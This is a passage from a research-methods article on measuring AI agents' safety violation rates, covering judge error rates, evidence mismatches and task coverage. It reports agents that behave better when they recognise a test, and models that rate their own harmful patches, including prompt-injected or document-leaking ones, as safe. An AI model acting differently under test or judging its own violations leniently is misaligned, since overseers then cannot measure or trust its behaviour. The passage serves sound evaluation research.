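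A good control is a set of reference histories that the agent wrote itself. The tester lets the agent attempt each task many times and selects the runs with careful openings. If the agent is safer after these openings than after its others, the editor's style cannot explain the difference, although the careful openings may still have come from easier situations. For edited runs, the tester can also give the editor examples of the agent's writing to imitate. Wang and colleagues found that imitating a model's own responses made insertions harder to detect.

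Agents may also be able to tell they are being tested, as the Claude models in UK AISI's study could. This affects the gap only if one form of the test is easier to recognize. A teacher-forced test might use logs from real customers, while the free-running test uses an obviously artificial mailbox. If the agent behaves better when it notices a test, its free-running rate will be too low. Both tests should use the same environment, and after each test the tester can ask the agent whether it thought it was being tested.

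### Judges that see different evidence

A judge also needs the same evidence in both tests. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails a slide deck to a group at a user's request. This looks like a routine internal email in the transcript, but the group includes an external address. A judge can discover this only by looking up the group's members.

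If a teacher-forced test discards the proposed action, there is no resulting state to inspect. A judge that reads only the transcript in teacher-forced tests but checks the mailbox after free runs will find this kind of leak only in the free runs, which creates a false gap. The procedure above avoids this by executing the proposed action in a disposable copy of the environment.

Research on task completion suggests that evaluators are much more accurate when they have access to the environment. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 runs. A program that read the application's exact state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while a language model that read the run matched it on 95. Some of the agents' mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as putting two entries in one spreadsheet cell instead of two. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges with tools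 and access to the environment averaged 0.13 higher on F1 than judges without them. Neither result is about safety violations, which may be easier or harder to see.

State checks find only the kinds of harm that someone has written a rule for. A check of the final state also misses a file that the agent posted and then took down. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) therefore uses scripts to check the final state and a language model to judge the agent's thoughts and actions. It also reports how often the model judges a run safe when a script found actual harm. A tester should calculate this rate separately for each kind of history, since a judge that misses more harm in free runs will hide part of the gap.

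Ordinary judging errors can make a small gap much harder to detect. On *ATBench*, GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but only 68.5% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Since the benchmark has 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs, this implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. With these error rates, true episode rates of 2% and 4% would appear as about 40.5% and 41.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 42,000 runs per condition, compared with 1,140 without judging errors. *ATBench* is deliberately difficult, so a judge may do better with clear rules and simpler tasks.

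The judge's error rates may also differ between the two tests. If the judge wrongly flags 40% of safe free runs but 35% of safe continuations from demonstrations, this difference alone creates a gap of about 5 points. To check for this, the tester needs human labels for a sample of each kind of run. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) checked its judge against human experts on 250 tasks for each of two agents.

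### Judges that favor their own work

Using the agent's own model as the judge adds another risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate how likely they were to be correct, then ran the patches against tests. They varied only how the rating request presented the patch. The model rated it in the same response, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch (the fresh-context version).

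AUROC measures the judge's accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one. When the judge rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. For patches written by another model, it was 0.99 in all three formats. A tester who validated the judge only on other models' work would therefore have missed the drop in accuracy.

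The bias also affected safety ratings. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when the request implied that the models had written it themselves. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Telling the judge who wrote a patch usually changed the rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

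If an agent judges its own free runs in the same conversation, it may miss violations and make the measured violation rate in free runs too low. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new context. Using a different model as the judge and hiding the source of each history would remove further differences between the tests. If the judge also selected the training data, the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge rather than to act safely. Plaut avoided this by training on one evaluator's scores and testing with the other.

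### Unequal task coverage

Even with identical histories and a perfect judge, a gap can appear if the two tests cover different tasks. The 78 saved states in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* came from only 43 of the 55 tasks available for training. A test can also lose tasks if runs fail before the cut or if the editor cannot repair them.

Suppose the agent has a violation rate of 2% on the 43 tasks with usable histories and 10% on the other 12, regardless of who wrote the history. The teacher-forced rate, measured only on the 43 tasks, is 2%, while the free-running rate on all 55 is 3.7%. The 1.7-point difference looks like a safety gap, but it comes from the 12 extra tasks, since the agent behaves the same way on both kinds of history.

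*OpenAgentSafety* calculates its violation rates only over tasks in which the agent reached a state where it could be unsafe. This helps separate unsafe behaviour from weakness, but a weaker agent reaches such states in fewer tasks, and those tasks may be the easier ones. Comparing its free-running rate on those tasks with a teacher-forced rate on all tasks would again mix different sets of tasks. The tester should calculate the gap only on tasks that have both free-running and teacher-forced results, give each task the same weight in both tests, and report the free-running rate for the remaining tasks separately.
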